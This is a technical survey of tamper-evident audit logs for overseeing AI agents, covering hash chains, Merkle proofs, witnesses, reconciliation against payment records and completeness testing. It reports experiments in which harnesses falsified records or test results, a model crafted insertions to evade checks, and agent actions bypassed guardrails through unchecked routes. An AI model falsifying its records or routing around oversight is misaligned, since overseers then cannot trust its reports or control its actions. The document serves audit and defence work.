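Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that the scheme also lets an intruder delete the newest records, which are the ones most likely to show the break-in. The remaining tags are all still valid, so they don't reveal the deletion, and the server doesn't know how many records to expect until the machine closes the log. An intruder can also change older records, recompute the chain and make a new final tag with the current key. The old tags no longer match, but a reader who checks only the latest tag can miss this, because detecting the edits requires checking each tag.

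Their remedy combines all the tags into one that covers the whole log and erases each earlier version of that combined tag. To pass off a shorter log as complete, the intruder would need the combined tag from when the log was that short, which has been erased. However, a failed check doesn't reveal which record changed.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues tried to fix this with a system called Nitro (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2025). (The email case is by a different Zhao.) Nitro occasionally saves the combined tag next to the records, which narrows down where a change happened. It encrypts the saved tags because an intruder could otherwise restore an old one and delete everything logged after it.

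Nitro records requests that programs make to the Linux operating system. It is fast, outperforming earlier systems by 10 to 25 times in stress tests and by 2 to 10 times with ordinary software such as a web browser. It lost almost no records, while the other systems lost between 31% and 98% under the same load. QuickLog2, the best earlier system of this type, relies on the standard Linux audit software, which discards records when it is busy. As a result, it lost more than 90% of records in most of the stress tests, a loss that cryptography can't prevent.

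Nitro is fast partly because it keeps signed records in memory, for up to 0.2 seconds in one buffer and about a second in the next. Those records are safe from tampering, but a power cut would erase them. The current combined tag is also in memory, so after a crash an auditor presumably couldn't tell whether the crash or an intruder had removed the last second of records. A variant called Nitro-R saves more time by dropping repeated entries within one second. An oversight log shouldn't copy that feature, because an auditor may be looking for two identical refunds in one second.

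### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

Checking a hash chain means reading all of it, which is slow for a large log and exposes every customer's records to the auditor. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash is left, the root. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d:

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

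Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether record 2 is in the log. The operator sends the record along with a and H(c ‖ d). The auditor hashes the record to get b, computes H(a ‖ b), hashes that together with H(c ‖ d), and compares the result with the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and besides the record itself, the operator has to send only two hashes and no other customer's data.

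A consistency proof shows that the operator has added records to a log without changing the earlier ones. *RFC 9162*, an experimental internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the example of a log with seven records. An auditor who saw the log when it had four records holds the old root hash, k. Those four records make up the left half of the new tree, so the new root must be H(k ‖ l), where l is the hash of the right half. The operator sends l, and the auditor computes H(k ‖ l) and compares it with the new root. If the operator had changed record 2, the hash of the left half would no longer be k, and the result would not match the new root.

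Proofs stay short because each level of the tree adds only one hash. For a million records, an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a consistency proof needs at most 21. Doubling the log adds one more hash. In Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proving that one event was present in a log of 80 million could take 800 MB with a hash chain, but took 3 KB with their tree. Their 2009 prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine made the signatures.

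A consistency proof covers only the hashes in the tree. An operator could alter the stored records without changing the tree, and the mismatch would appear only when someone requested an altered record. If the operator altered 100 records in a million, an auditor who requested 1,000 at random would have about a one in ten chance of getting an altered one. An auditor with access to the whole log should therefore recompute the root from every record, which takes seconds.

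Somebody also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident at all if the operator knows that nobody will check a particular record or checkpoint.

### When two readers see different logs

An operator could keep two versions of the log, one in which the agent paid 450 dollars and one in which it paid 45, and show each to a different auditor. Both versions would pass every check described so far. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party, but they leave the remedy to other work.

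Readers can compare checkpoints to check that the operator has shown them all the same log. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors share checkpoints with each other, or that the operator publish them where everyone can see them. Outside organisations can also act as witnesses, each storing the last checkpoint it signed. When the operator presents a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and signs only if the proof is valid.

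The number of signatures readers require affects whether the operator can get two conflicting histories accepted. If there are three witnesses and readers accept only checkpoints that at least two have signed, any two accepted checkpoints have a witness in common, and an honest witness won't sign conflicting histories. If one signature were enough, the operator could show each history to a different witness.

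Witnesses see only hashes, so the operator doesn't have to share customer data with them, but they can't tell whether the records are true or whether some are missing. They also don't protect records added since the last checkpoint. If a refund agent makes a decision every two seconds and the operator submits a checkpoint every hour, someone could change up to 1,800 records at any time without being detected. More frequent checkpoints would take little computing time, since Beshane's system built and signed a tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. Beshane's signed receipts also cover part of the interval between checkpoints, if clients keep them.

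A checkpoint held elsewhere also exposes truncation. If a witness has signed that the log had 5,000 records at noon and the operator later produces only 4,990, the operator must account for the missing records, whether an intruder deleted them or a crash destroyed them.

### What Certificate Transparency has taught

Certificate Transparency has used logs like these since 2013. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. An authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked can issue a certificate to an impostor, so authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to include the certificate, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without enough receipts. Volunteers and companies run monitors that download the logs, recompute their roots and look for certificates that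 the website's owner never requested.

Certificate Transparency logs have proved difficult to run. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's operation. In six cases, a log issued receipts for certificates but never added them to its tree. This can happen because many logs issue the receipt first and add the certificate later. Ayer recommends that a log issue a receipt only after it has signed and stored the new root. The equivalent rule for an AI oversight log is to store each decision before answering the agent.

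agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single wrong bit ended a log called Yeti 2022. On 30 June 2021, the monitor Cert Spotter calculated a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and it didn't match the root that the log had signed. The cause was one entry whose hash had a flipped bit, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. To confirm this, the monitor's owner flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn until the result matched the tree.

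The operator of Yeti 2022 couldn't repair the log. To do so, it would have had to find a certificate that produced the faulty hash, which is computationally infeasible, or sign a second root for the same number of entries, which is what a dishonest operator would do. The log became read-only, and browsers stopped relying on it. Users noticed nothing, because each certificate carries receipts from several logs.

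Hashes also can't restore lost data. In September 2022, DigiCert had a problem while preparing to move its Yeti logs to a larger cluster of machines, and it didn't expect to recover the database (Rowley, 2022, in *Yeti CT log database issue*). Other failures came from configuration. One operator reused a log's signing key for a test log, so the same key signed two conflicting histories. An operator of an oversight log could easily make the same mistake by copying production settings to a test system.

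The design has since become simpler. Ayer argues that an append-only log should keep its data in fixed, numbered files instead of a database, because it never updates or deletes anything. Ayer estimates that this change, issuing receipts later and better protection against configuration mistakes would together have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, tested logs built from such files for a year and found them more efficient and easier to run reliably (McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*). It then decided to close its older logs on 28 February 2026 (Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*), and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only the new kind. For an oversight log, the decision point could still commit each record to a database, and another program could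 then build the tree as files from those records.

An oversight log lacks some of the features that make Certificate Transparency work. Its records are private, so outsiders can't download them and find a wrong bit. There is usually only one log, so a fault like Yeti's would leave a permanent mismatch that looks like tampering. The operator can reduce this risk by recomputing the root with a second program before signing each checkpoint. Browsers also give certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate, but payment companies don't refuse refunds that lack a log receipt. An operator could set up its own payment gateway to refuse them.

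### What Agent Flight Recorder promises

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these methods in a prototype for AI agents. The prototype puts each action's record in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every batch of records (100, for example). It then combines the tree's root with the previous batch's hash and publishes the new 32-byte hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Each published hash depends on the one before, so a missing batch is detectable.

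The team altered, deleted or moved records at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 records. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last record, just as in the four-record example. With the trees added, the checker detected those too, because it compared the record with a hash saved when the batch closed. This works only if the intruder hasn't also replaced the saved hash, and according to the paper, detecting truncation after a break-in requires copies on another machine. Only the version with published hashes detected a second, conflicting log.

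The cryptography is fast, with a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event. The cost of publishing depends on the network. For the refund agent, which makes a decision every two seconds, batches of 100 would mean about 13,000 publications a month. At the paper's assumed prices, these would cost about $89,000 on the main Ethereum network, or $30 on a network that runs on top of it. Records would stay unprotected for up to 200 seconds while their batch fills.

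Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the system. It doesn't record actions that bypass it, and it can't detect that someone left a record out before a batch closed. It can't guarantee that anything written after an intruder takes over is reliable. If the operator loses the full records, the published hash shows that a log existed but not what was in it. The agent keeps working when the blockchain is unavailable, and an operator can delay publication on purpose, so somebody has to watch for late hashes.

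### What each method assumes about the operator

Unlike the other methods, which expose changes, write-once storage prevents them. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cloud services offer similar software locks, though an administrator with the right permission can remove some of them. In slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach object that write-once appliances are secure only if they work correctly, which an outsider can't easily check.

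| Method | What an auditor has to assume | What a dishonest operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The operator can't remove the lock or swap the device | Alter records before they reach the storage |
| Operator's signature | The operator won't sign a second version | Rewrite and re-sign the whole log |
| Erased keys | The operator was honest until a break-in and kept no old keys | Keep the first key and rewrite everything |
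| Outside witnesses | Enough witnesses are honest, and readers check their signatures | Alter records made since the last checkpoint |
| Public ledger | The ledger keeps running, and readers know which account is the operator's | Alter records made since the last published hash, or delay the next one |

None of these methods stops an operator from leaving a record out in the first place.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think the public ledger's advantage lies in disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. They didn't test it against the alternatives, and they accept that a chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits. Where an operator and its auditor already know each other, sending the auditor a checkpoint every few minutes seems simpler and gives much the same protection, if the auditor keeps the checkpoints. If several auditors read the log, they should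 compare the checkpoints they received.

### Erasing personal data from a chained log

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. An operator can comply without breaking the chain if it stores customers' messages outside the chain and puts only a keyed hash of each message inside it. The operator generates two new random keys for each message, one to encrypt the text and one to compute the hash. To erase a message, the operator deletes both keys, including any backup copies.

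Deleting only the encrypted message may not be enough, because copies can survive in backups or in write-once storage that nobody can erase. Those copies are unreadable without the key.

Deleting a record's encryption key doesn't make the record permanently unreadable if someone can recreate the key. Agent Flight Recorder derives each record's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate a deleted record key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. In a batch of 100, that could mean re-encrypting the other 99 records. The system derives batch keys from a master secret, so it seems that anyone with that secret could also recreate a destroyed batch key. Independent random keys avoid this problem, but the system has to store more of them.

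It is less certain whether deleting a key legally counts as erasure. According to the paper, that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining fields can still be linked to a person. An operation ID can probably be linked to a person if it also appears in the payment company's files.

Erasure also destroys evidence, leaving only the decision fields. Even if the customer kept a copy of the message, the auditor couldn't confirm that it matches the original, because checking it against the hash requires the deleted key.

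A dishonest operator could use erasure requests as a pretext for removing awkward messages. The log should therefore record each erasure, with the date, the reason, the person who approved it and the entries affected. For records that reach the end of their retention period, Crosby and Wallach describe a tree whose hashes also cover attributes such as dates. The operator can then delete old records and prove that each met the agreed rule for deletion.

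## Testing whether the log is complete

A log can pass every signature, hash and checkpoint test and still lack records. Zhao proves that auditors can't rule this out from the operator's own log, and this result narrows down which tests are worth running.

### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

Suppose an operator claims that every refund its agent made in March followed the policy. An auditor reads the log and applies a rule to judge the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

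1. Imagine that the agent made 100 refunds in March, all within the policy, and the log has 100 records. The claim is true.
2. Now imagine a different March with the same 100 refunds and one more that broke the policy, which the agent's software left out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The log is identical in both cases, including its hashes, signatures and checkpoints, so the rule has to return the same verdict for both.
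4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" in the first. A sound rule can therefore return only "undecidable".

By the same reasoning, no set of records can support the claim if the agent could have made one more forbidden refund without changing anything the auditor reads.

Zhao assumes that the operator may leave actions out of its own records but never invents them. Zhao also assumes that independent writers, such as a payment company, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the operator can't alter those records. The first assumption is generous to the operator, because if it can also invent records, an auditor can't even use its log to establish that the listed refunds took place.

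The proof also depends on the omission in step 2 being possible. If a payment gateway refused every refund that lacked a log receipt, and the agent had no other way to pay, the second March couldn't happen. But the auditor would need evidence about the gateway from outside the log to know this.

An auditor can use an independent record to distinguish the two cases. If the payment company lists 101 refunds, the log is missing one. The list doesn't show whether the policy allowed the extra refund, so the auditor also needs a complete record of permissions, as in the email case.

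### What harnesses leave out of their own records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 16 agent frameworks with public source code kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Three had an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other 13 had nothing similar. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company gave the same verdict for 15 of the 16 frameworks.

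The team then added a hash chain to the record written by aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to falsify that record. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a statement that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider had written.

Another harness, SWE-agent, lost content even when unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records lacked tool calls that the model had made, 37 out of 412 in total. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that contained several calls, which SWE-agent doesn't accept, 14 included an argument that it rejects, and two were unexplained. SWE-agent refused the replies it didn't accept and asked the model to try again, but it recorded neither the replies nor the refusals.

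Because the refused calls never ran, their omission matters little to an auditor who only wants to count executed actions. But an auditor who wants to know what the model tried to do would miss the attempts that failed. Only 33 of the 365 unaltered records from the study's five harnesses would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal whether a record had been altered in a study by Dai and colleagues. They copied 115 records, removed, changed or added one item in each copy, and asked readers whether each copy had been altered.

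| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean copies called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but largely because it flagged everything as suspicious. In 74% to 91% of runs, the models read the records well enough to name the fault the agent had been working on. They also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

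Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Newer models may be better at spotting clumsy edits, but no reader can detect an omission from the text alone if what remains is consistent.

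### A second account from outside the harness

Dai and colleagues therefore kept a ledger outside the harness. A proxy logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and a separate program logged the processes the harness started and the files it changed. In the strictest test, the harness couldn't write to the ledger and could reach the network only through the proxy.

Two checks compared the ledger with the harness's record. The first was for omissions, which were items in the ledger that were missing from the record. The second was for additions or changes, which were items in the record that were missing from the ledger.

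For the strictest test, the team fixed the comparison rules before the records existed. It ran three harnesses a total of 84 times and made 66 altered copies of the resulting records. The checks detected 64 of the alterations: 19 of 19 additions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for additions and changes flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The omission check flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, but these really did lack tool calls.

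In an earlier test, the checks reported 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions the team had named in advance, they also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms had a harmless cause: the harness never sends a final tool output back to the model. After the team added exemptions for such cases, the checks flagged only one clean record. An operator setting up a similar comparison should probably expect many false alarms at first, and should record each exemption because it can also hide a real alteration.

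The team also gave a model the rules and asked it to add 100 statements that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A one-line change to the rules, made after the first 50 attempts, caught every attempt in the second 50, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The false result then appeared in both the harness's record and the ledger's copy of the model traffic. The ledger still exposed all 11 cases because it also held the test process's exit code, which indicated a failure.

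The method has practical limits. The ledger holds only an exit code for the last tool output in a run, so a change to that output's text can go unnoticed. An operator that controls the ledger can also rewrite it. The model provider's stored copies can guard against that, and they matched the ledger on all 708 calls in the strictest test. For two harnesses added later, however, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. The study covered one operator and 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, so it doesn't show how well the matching would work for thousands of agents over a year.

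Latency and storage are unlikely to be the obstacle. The proxy added about one millisecond per call, and the ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, mostly because it stored repeated copies of files that two harnesses kept rewriting.

### Choosing an independent record

The ledger works for coding agents because most of what they do happens on one machine. A refund agent's most important action happens at a payment company, so its auditor needs a record from that company. Which record to use depends on the claim being tested and on whom the auditor is checking.

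| Record | Writer | What it can show | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of payments | Payment company | Every refund paid, with its amount and time | Refused refunds, and who approved the others |
| Stored model calls | Model provider | What the model received and replied | Whether any tool acted on the reply |
| Gateway log | Whoever runs the gateway | Every request that passed through it | Actions that took another route |
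| Kernel sensor on the agent's machine | Usually the operator | Processes, files and network connections | Amounts, and the purpose of a connection |

A kernel sensor records activity in the core of the operating system, so it is independent of the harness. But it offers much less protection against a dishonest operator, because the operator usually controls the machine. The payment company's list is independent of both the harness and the operator. It is better for the auditor to get this list directly from the payment company, because an operator who exports it could delete rows before handing it over.

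Provider copies may not be available for long, and a zero-retention contract rules them out. Dai and colleagues fetched theirs within 24 hours.

The agent's own summary of its work can't show that the log is complete. It isn't an independent record, since the same system produces it, and summaries are meant to leave things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed 5,115 sessions and found that the agents' reports referred to an average of only 9.4% of the actions executed. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims.

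### Matching in both directions

With the payment list in hand, the auditor can compare it with the log:

1. Fix the period and the types of action before opening either record.
2. Look up every payment in the log by its operation ID. This tests completeness.
3. Look up every refund that the log marks as paid in the payment list. This tests what accountants call occurrence, whether the recorded events happened.
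4. Compare the amount, currency and recipient in each matching pair.
5. Find a reason for every mismatch.

This works only if the payment company receives the operation ID. Matching by amount and date would not distinguish between two customers who each received $45 on the same day.

Suppose the log has 5,000 paid refunds for March and the payment company lists 5,004. Matching the two lists refund by refund shows that 4,990 refunds agree completely and 21 don't. An auditor who compared only the totals would see a difference of four and might attribute it to timing.

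| Mismatch | Number | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without a log record | 11 | Six records are stuck in the harness's local queue. An employee made two refunds by hand. Two have log times just after midnight on 1 April. One has no explanation. |
| Log record without a payment | 7 | Five payments were still pending and appear two days later. Two records are false. |
| Different amounts | 3 | The guardrail reduced the refunds, but the log kept the amounts that the agent requested. |

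These mismatches need different remedies. The six stuck records point to a delivery fault, and the agent didn't make the two manual refunds. The unexplained payment could mean that a record was lost, that a refund bypassed the guardrail, or that someone used a stolen key. The payment company may be able to identify the key behind the request. Until someone explains that payment, the auditor can't support the claim that all of March's refunds complied.

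The auditor should compare payments with outcomes rather than with "allow" decisions, because an "allow" decision may never have reached the agent. The auditor should then check separately that each payment has a decision.

If there are too many payments to match each one to the log, the auditor can check a random sample. The sample has to come from the payment list, because a sample from the log can't include payments that the log is missing.

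### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and planted records

Reconciliation usually happens days or months later, so operators also need tests that run all the time. Some records, such as those of refunds that the guardrail refused, have no independent counterpart to reconcile against.

Checking sequence numbers is the easiest test, but it can't show how many records are missing after the last one that arrived. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated losses from agents' logs and estimated the true number of actions from the gaps in the numbering. The method's 95% range contained the true number in 94% of trials when records disappeared one at a time, but in none when they disappeared in blocks of 12. The method also failed in nearly every trial when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, because those actions never received a number.

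Heartbeats, records that the logging program writes at regular intervals even when nothing is happening, help detect records missing from the end of the log. Each heartbeat should include the latest sequence number. If the 14:05 heartbeat gives the number 5,000 and the store holds nothing after 4,990, ten records are missing or late. If no heartbeat arrives, the program or its connection has probably failed, which would otherwise look the same as a period with no activity.

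The heartbeat has to come from the program that writes the decision records and pass through the same queue. Otherwise it could keep arriving after the recorder has failed. The alert for a missing heartbeat should come from a separate system, because the log's usual monitoring can fail too, as OpenAI's did. If the heartbeat is sent once a minute, a refund agent that makes a decision every two seconds could still lose up to 30 records in a crash before the next heartbeat.

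Heartbeats are small and all alike, so they can still arrive when a size limit or a wrong field type removes real records. An operator can detect these losses by planting test records, which means sending requests through the agent's normal route that should each leave a known record, then searching for those records where an auditor would. Korman and Datadog found gaps in Microsoft's logs in much the same way.

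*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) includes such a test in its software for measuring what guardrails check. Before each measurement, the software sends one action that the policy must refuse. It starts measuring only after the guardrail refuses the action and the refusal appears in the collected records. This prevents a guardrail that has started but isn't working yet from distorting the results.

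A refused refund is a convenient test because no money moves. But some logging rules keep refusals and discard allowed requests, so the operator should also plant small refunds that the guardrail will allow, paid to a test account. The tests should include long messages, foreign currencies and busy periods. An outside auditor may want to plant its own tests, since an operator that recognises a test record can handle it more carefully than a real one. Whoever plants the records should keep a list of them outside the log, to check whether any were lost and to exclude them from the totals.

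The checking software also needs testing. Shaw deliberately weakened a database to confirm that the checker could find lost decisions. More simply, an auditor can delete a few records from a copy of the log and confirm that reconciliation reports them as missing.

### Actions that never reach the guardrail

A test request that enters through the guardrail can't reveal actions that bypass it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including an ordinary tool call over HTTP, a direct network connection, and a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it ends. They then considered several positions for a control and worked out which routes it would always check from each one.

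| Position of the control | Routes it always checks, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 |
| Gateway that also carries local tool calls and blocks direct connections | 3, with 1 more blocked |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 |
| Operating system kernel | Up to 13 |

Five of the routes avoid every control outside the kernel:

- file or network operations that a tool performs directly inside the harness
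- requests through another program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- background processes
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Combining a gateway with the harness's own checks doesn't cover any of these.

To test the analysis, the team replayed the same 15 actions under each arrangement. A kernel sensor recorded what happened, and the software looked for a matching decision from the guardrail. With permission checks in the harness and a gateway in front of the tools, the guardrails checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight other actions, which included writing files and opening direct connections. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, checked seven of the eight other actions but none of the tool calls, because it can check only the operations that its developers have connected it to.

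The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the list comes from analysis. The test used no live model, so it didn't measure how often an agent would choose an unchecked route. "Checked" means only that the guardrail made a decision, which could have been a bad one.

For the refund agent, the kernel record could show that some process had connected to the payment company without a matching decision, and the payment list could then show how much money had moved. Giving the payment key only to the gateway would be better still, because the agent then couldn't pay anyone through a direct connection. The payment list would show whether this restriction was working.

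### How much a clean test proves

If every planted record arrives, the loss rate may still be above zero. Suppose each record has the same chance p of being lost, independently of the others. The chance that n test records all arrive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

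| Tests without a loss | The chance of loss could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an operator plants 3,000 records and none go missing, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 0.1%. An agent that makes a decision every two seconds makes about 1.3 million a month, so a loss rate just under that limit could still mean nearly 1,300 missing records a month. If one of the 3,000 planted records were missing, the limit would rise to about 0.16%, but finding out why that record disappeared would probably be more useful than the new percentage.

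The calculation also assumes that losses are independent, which isn't true during outages. Suppose records disappear in ten-minute outages. An operator that sends 3,000 test records at one a second finishes in 50 minutes and has tested only five ten-minute periods. The upper limit on the share of periods with an outage is 45%, not 0.1%. If the operator spreads the same records over 30 days, one every 14.4 minutes, each falls in a different ten-minute period. The 0.1% limit is then reasonable, as long as one outage doesn't make another more likely.

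Crash tests provide far fewer independent tests than decisions. Shaw found no missing records among 125,112 returned decisions. Treating each decision as a separate test would put the loss rate below 0.0024%, but Shaw rejects that figure because a crash endangers only the decisions made around the same moment. Each crash should count as one test instead, and the experiment had five runs for each type of fault. If a database crash had a 45% chance of losing a record, five crashes would still cause no loss about one time in 20.

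An operator needs 59 crashes without a loss to get the limit below 5% per crash. At five minutes per crash, an automated test could run them all in about five hours. The result would apply only to the kind of crash the operator tested. Killing a process doesn't test whether records survive a power cut, and crashing an idle system puts few records at risk.

### Estimating what both records missed

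Reconciliation finds events that one record has and the other lacks, but not any that are missing from both. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many of a second catch have marks.

Suppose an agent's log has 9,000 events, a gateway's log has 9,500, and 8,800 appear in both. The agent's log caught 8,800 of the gateway's 9,500 events, or 92.6%. If it caught the same share of all events, the total is 9,000 ÷ 0.926, or about 9,716. The two logs together contain 9,000 + 9,500 − 8,800 = 9,700 different events, so about 16 are missing from both. The formula gives the same answer directly:

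missing from both ≈ (only in the first × only in the second) ÷ in both = (200 × 700) ÷ 8,800 ≈ 16

Chance alone would make the 95% range roughly 8 to 24.

This works only if the two logs fail independently. Suppose both pass through one collector, which stops for a few minutes and loses another 500 events, so that they appear in neither log. The three counts are still 9,000, 9,500 and 8,800, and the estimate is still 16, but the true number is 516. No calculation on these counts can detect the extra 500, for the same reason that a complete-looking log can't support a claim in Zhao's proof.

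Theodoro produced this failure with real software. The test system replayed recorded agent sessions with 316 to 353 actions per run. Each run had two telemetry logs, and for 15 to 45 seconds the test shut down the programs that forwarded both. An estimate from the two logs had a 95% range that contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. On average, the estimate was 54 actions too low.

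The estimate improved a lot when Theodoro combined the telemetry with the state of the agent's environment at the end of the run. If the agent changed a customer record, the end state still shows the change after the telemetry fails, unless the agent later overwrote it. Theodoro also widened the range to allow for losses in blocks, and it then contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. The typical error was about four actions.

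Theodoro had planned 300 of these runs but excluded 23, most of them apparently because the laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%. The result also comes from one test system whose designer chose the tasks.

Other simulations gave bad estimates with no warning in the output. In one of two settings, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact ID cut the success rate from 95% to 40%. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that weren't visible in the end state, the rate fell to 19%. An auditor therefore has to check how the records travel, what they have in common and whether their IDs are exact before trusting the estimate.

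For a refund agent, the payment list would be a better second record than another telemetry log, because a failed collector at the shop doesn't affect it. Even an estimate of zero missing refunds couldn't support a claim that every refund complied with the policy, because the log could still be missing one that didn't.

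## Requirements for an oversight log and how to test them

An operator that wants a reliable log can follow one of several sets of requirements published in 2026. An important difference between them is whether the log must contain every record or only protect the records it has. A log missing a tenth of its records could meet a requirement that covers only protection.

### Complete records or protected ones

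Many of these sets are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for at most six months, and the IETF says one should be cited only as "work in progress". The drafts described here may change and aren't binding.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) gives one of the most detailed sets of requirements. Its first version let operators write every record after the action, and Sharif admits that such a log provides no evidence that a policy check stopped anything. The August revision requires each record to state whether the system wrote it before, during or after the action. If a guardrail blocks an action or refers it to a person, the system must write the record beforehand. In systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk under Annex III, the system must also write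 a record before any action that moves money, changes an outside system or hands work to another agent, then a second record of the outcome.

These rules would help the shop less than they seem to. Its refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the shop would have to record a refused refund in advance but could record an allowed one after paying it. A crash after the payment could still lose the record that an auditor most needs. The draft doesn't define "written", so a record in the operating system's cache might count as written. The only evidence that a record came first is the recorder's own statement. Outside timestamps could support that statement, but they are optional, and Sharif estimates that each takes 50 to 200 milliseconds to obtain.

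The draft does address missing records. It allows no gaps in the chain, so after a crash the system must add a record that documents the gap. Each session should end with a count of its records, which reveals any that are missing if the closing record survives. Sharif also recommends keeping two copies of the log under different control and comparing them hourly or daily. The comparison would reveal a record missing from only one copy, but not one that the recorder never wrote.

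For agents with stronger proof of identity, Sharif recommends a recorder independent of the agent, such as a gateway, because it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This is a reasonable defence against a misbehaving agent, but a weaker one against a dishonest operator, because the operator often runs both the agent and the recorder.

The draft also has a gap in how it protects stored records. When an operator erases personal data, a note containing the original record's hash replaces the record, so that checking software will accept the break in the chain. But the next record contains the same hash, so anyone able to edit the log could copy it into a false erasure note, and the software would accept the deletion.

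AIMS, a draft on identity and permissions for agents, has got further within the IETF than Sharif's draft. According to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the status page for an earlier version, a working group has adopted it. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the draft, not that it has approved the contents. Zhao reports that AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records and seven minimum fields, but these can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. An auditor couldn't read a refund's amount from either draft's required fields, because AIMS omits the action's arguments and Sharif's tool-call records contain only a hash of them.

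Other drafts define signed receipts for single decisions or actions. The receipts in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) identify who decided, the tool, the policy result and the time. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, links receipts in a chain and states that someone with only the records and the signer's public key can detect the deletion of any earlier receipt. This claim seems too strong for the newest receipts, since a chain still passes its checks after they are deleted from its end.

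Chueayen (2026) cautions in *AI Attestation Receipts* that these receipts don't establish that a decision was correct, safe or lawful. If someone steals the signing key years later, no one can tell from the format alone which older receipts are genuine. Chueayen suggests an append-only log or outside witnesses as possible remedies.

*Cedulon Decision Profile* (Dogru, 2026) is the draft closest to what an auditor of refunds needs. It builds on a method that compares signed spending receipts with an authenticated extract of the payment system's records. Within a declared set of payments, the method checks that every payment has a receipt and that every receipt for a completed payment has a matching payment. The profile extends this method to agents' decisions and their effects. The comparison still covers only the declared set, so it would miss a payment from an undeclared account.

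Outside the IETF, AWS recommends steps that protect only the records that reach the log, though it warns that logging only errors leaves an incomplete picture. Tallam requires complete records and would block an action unless every relevant control confirms it. Tallam argues for these guarantees but does not formally prove them.

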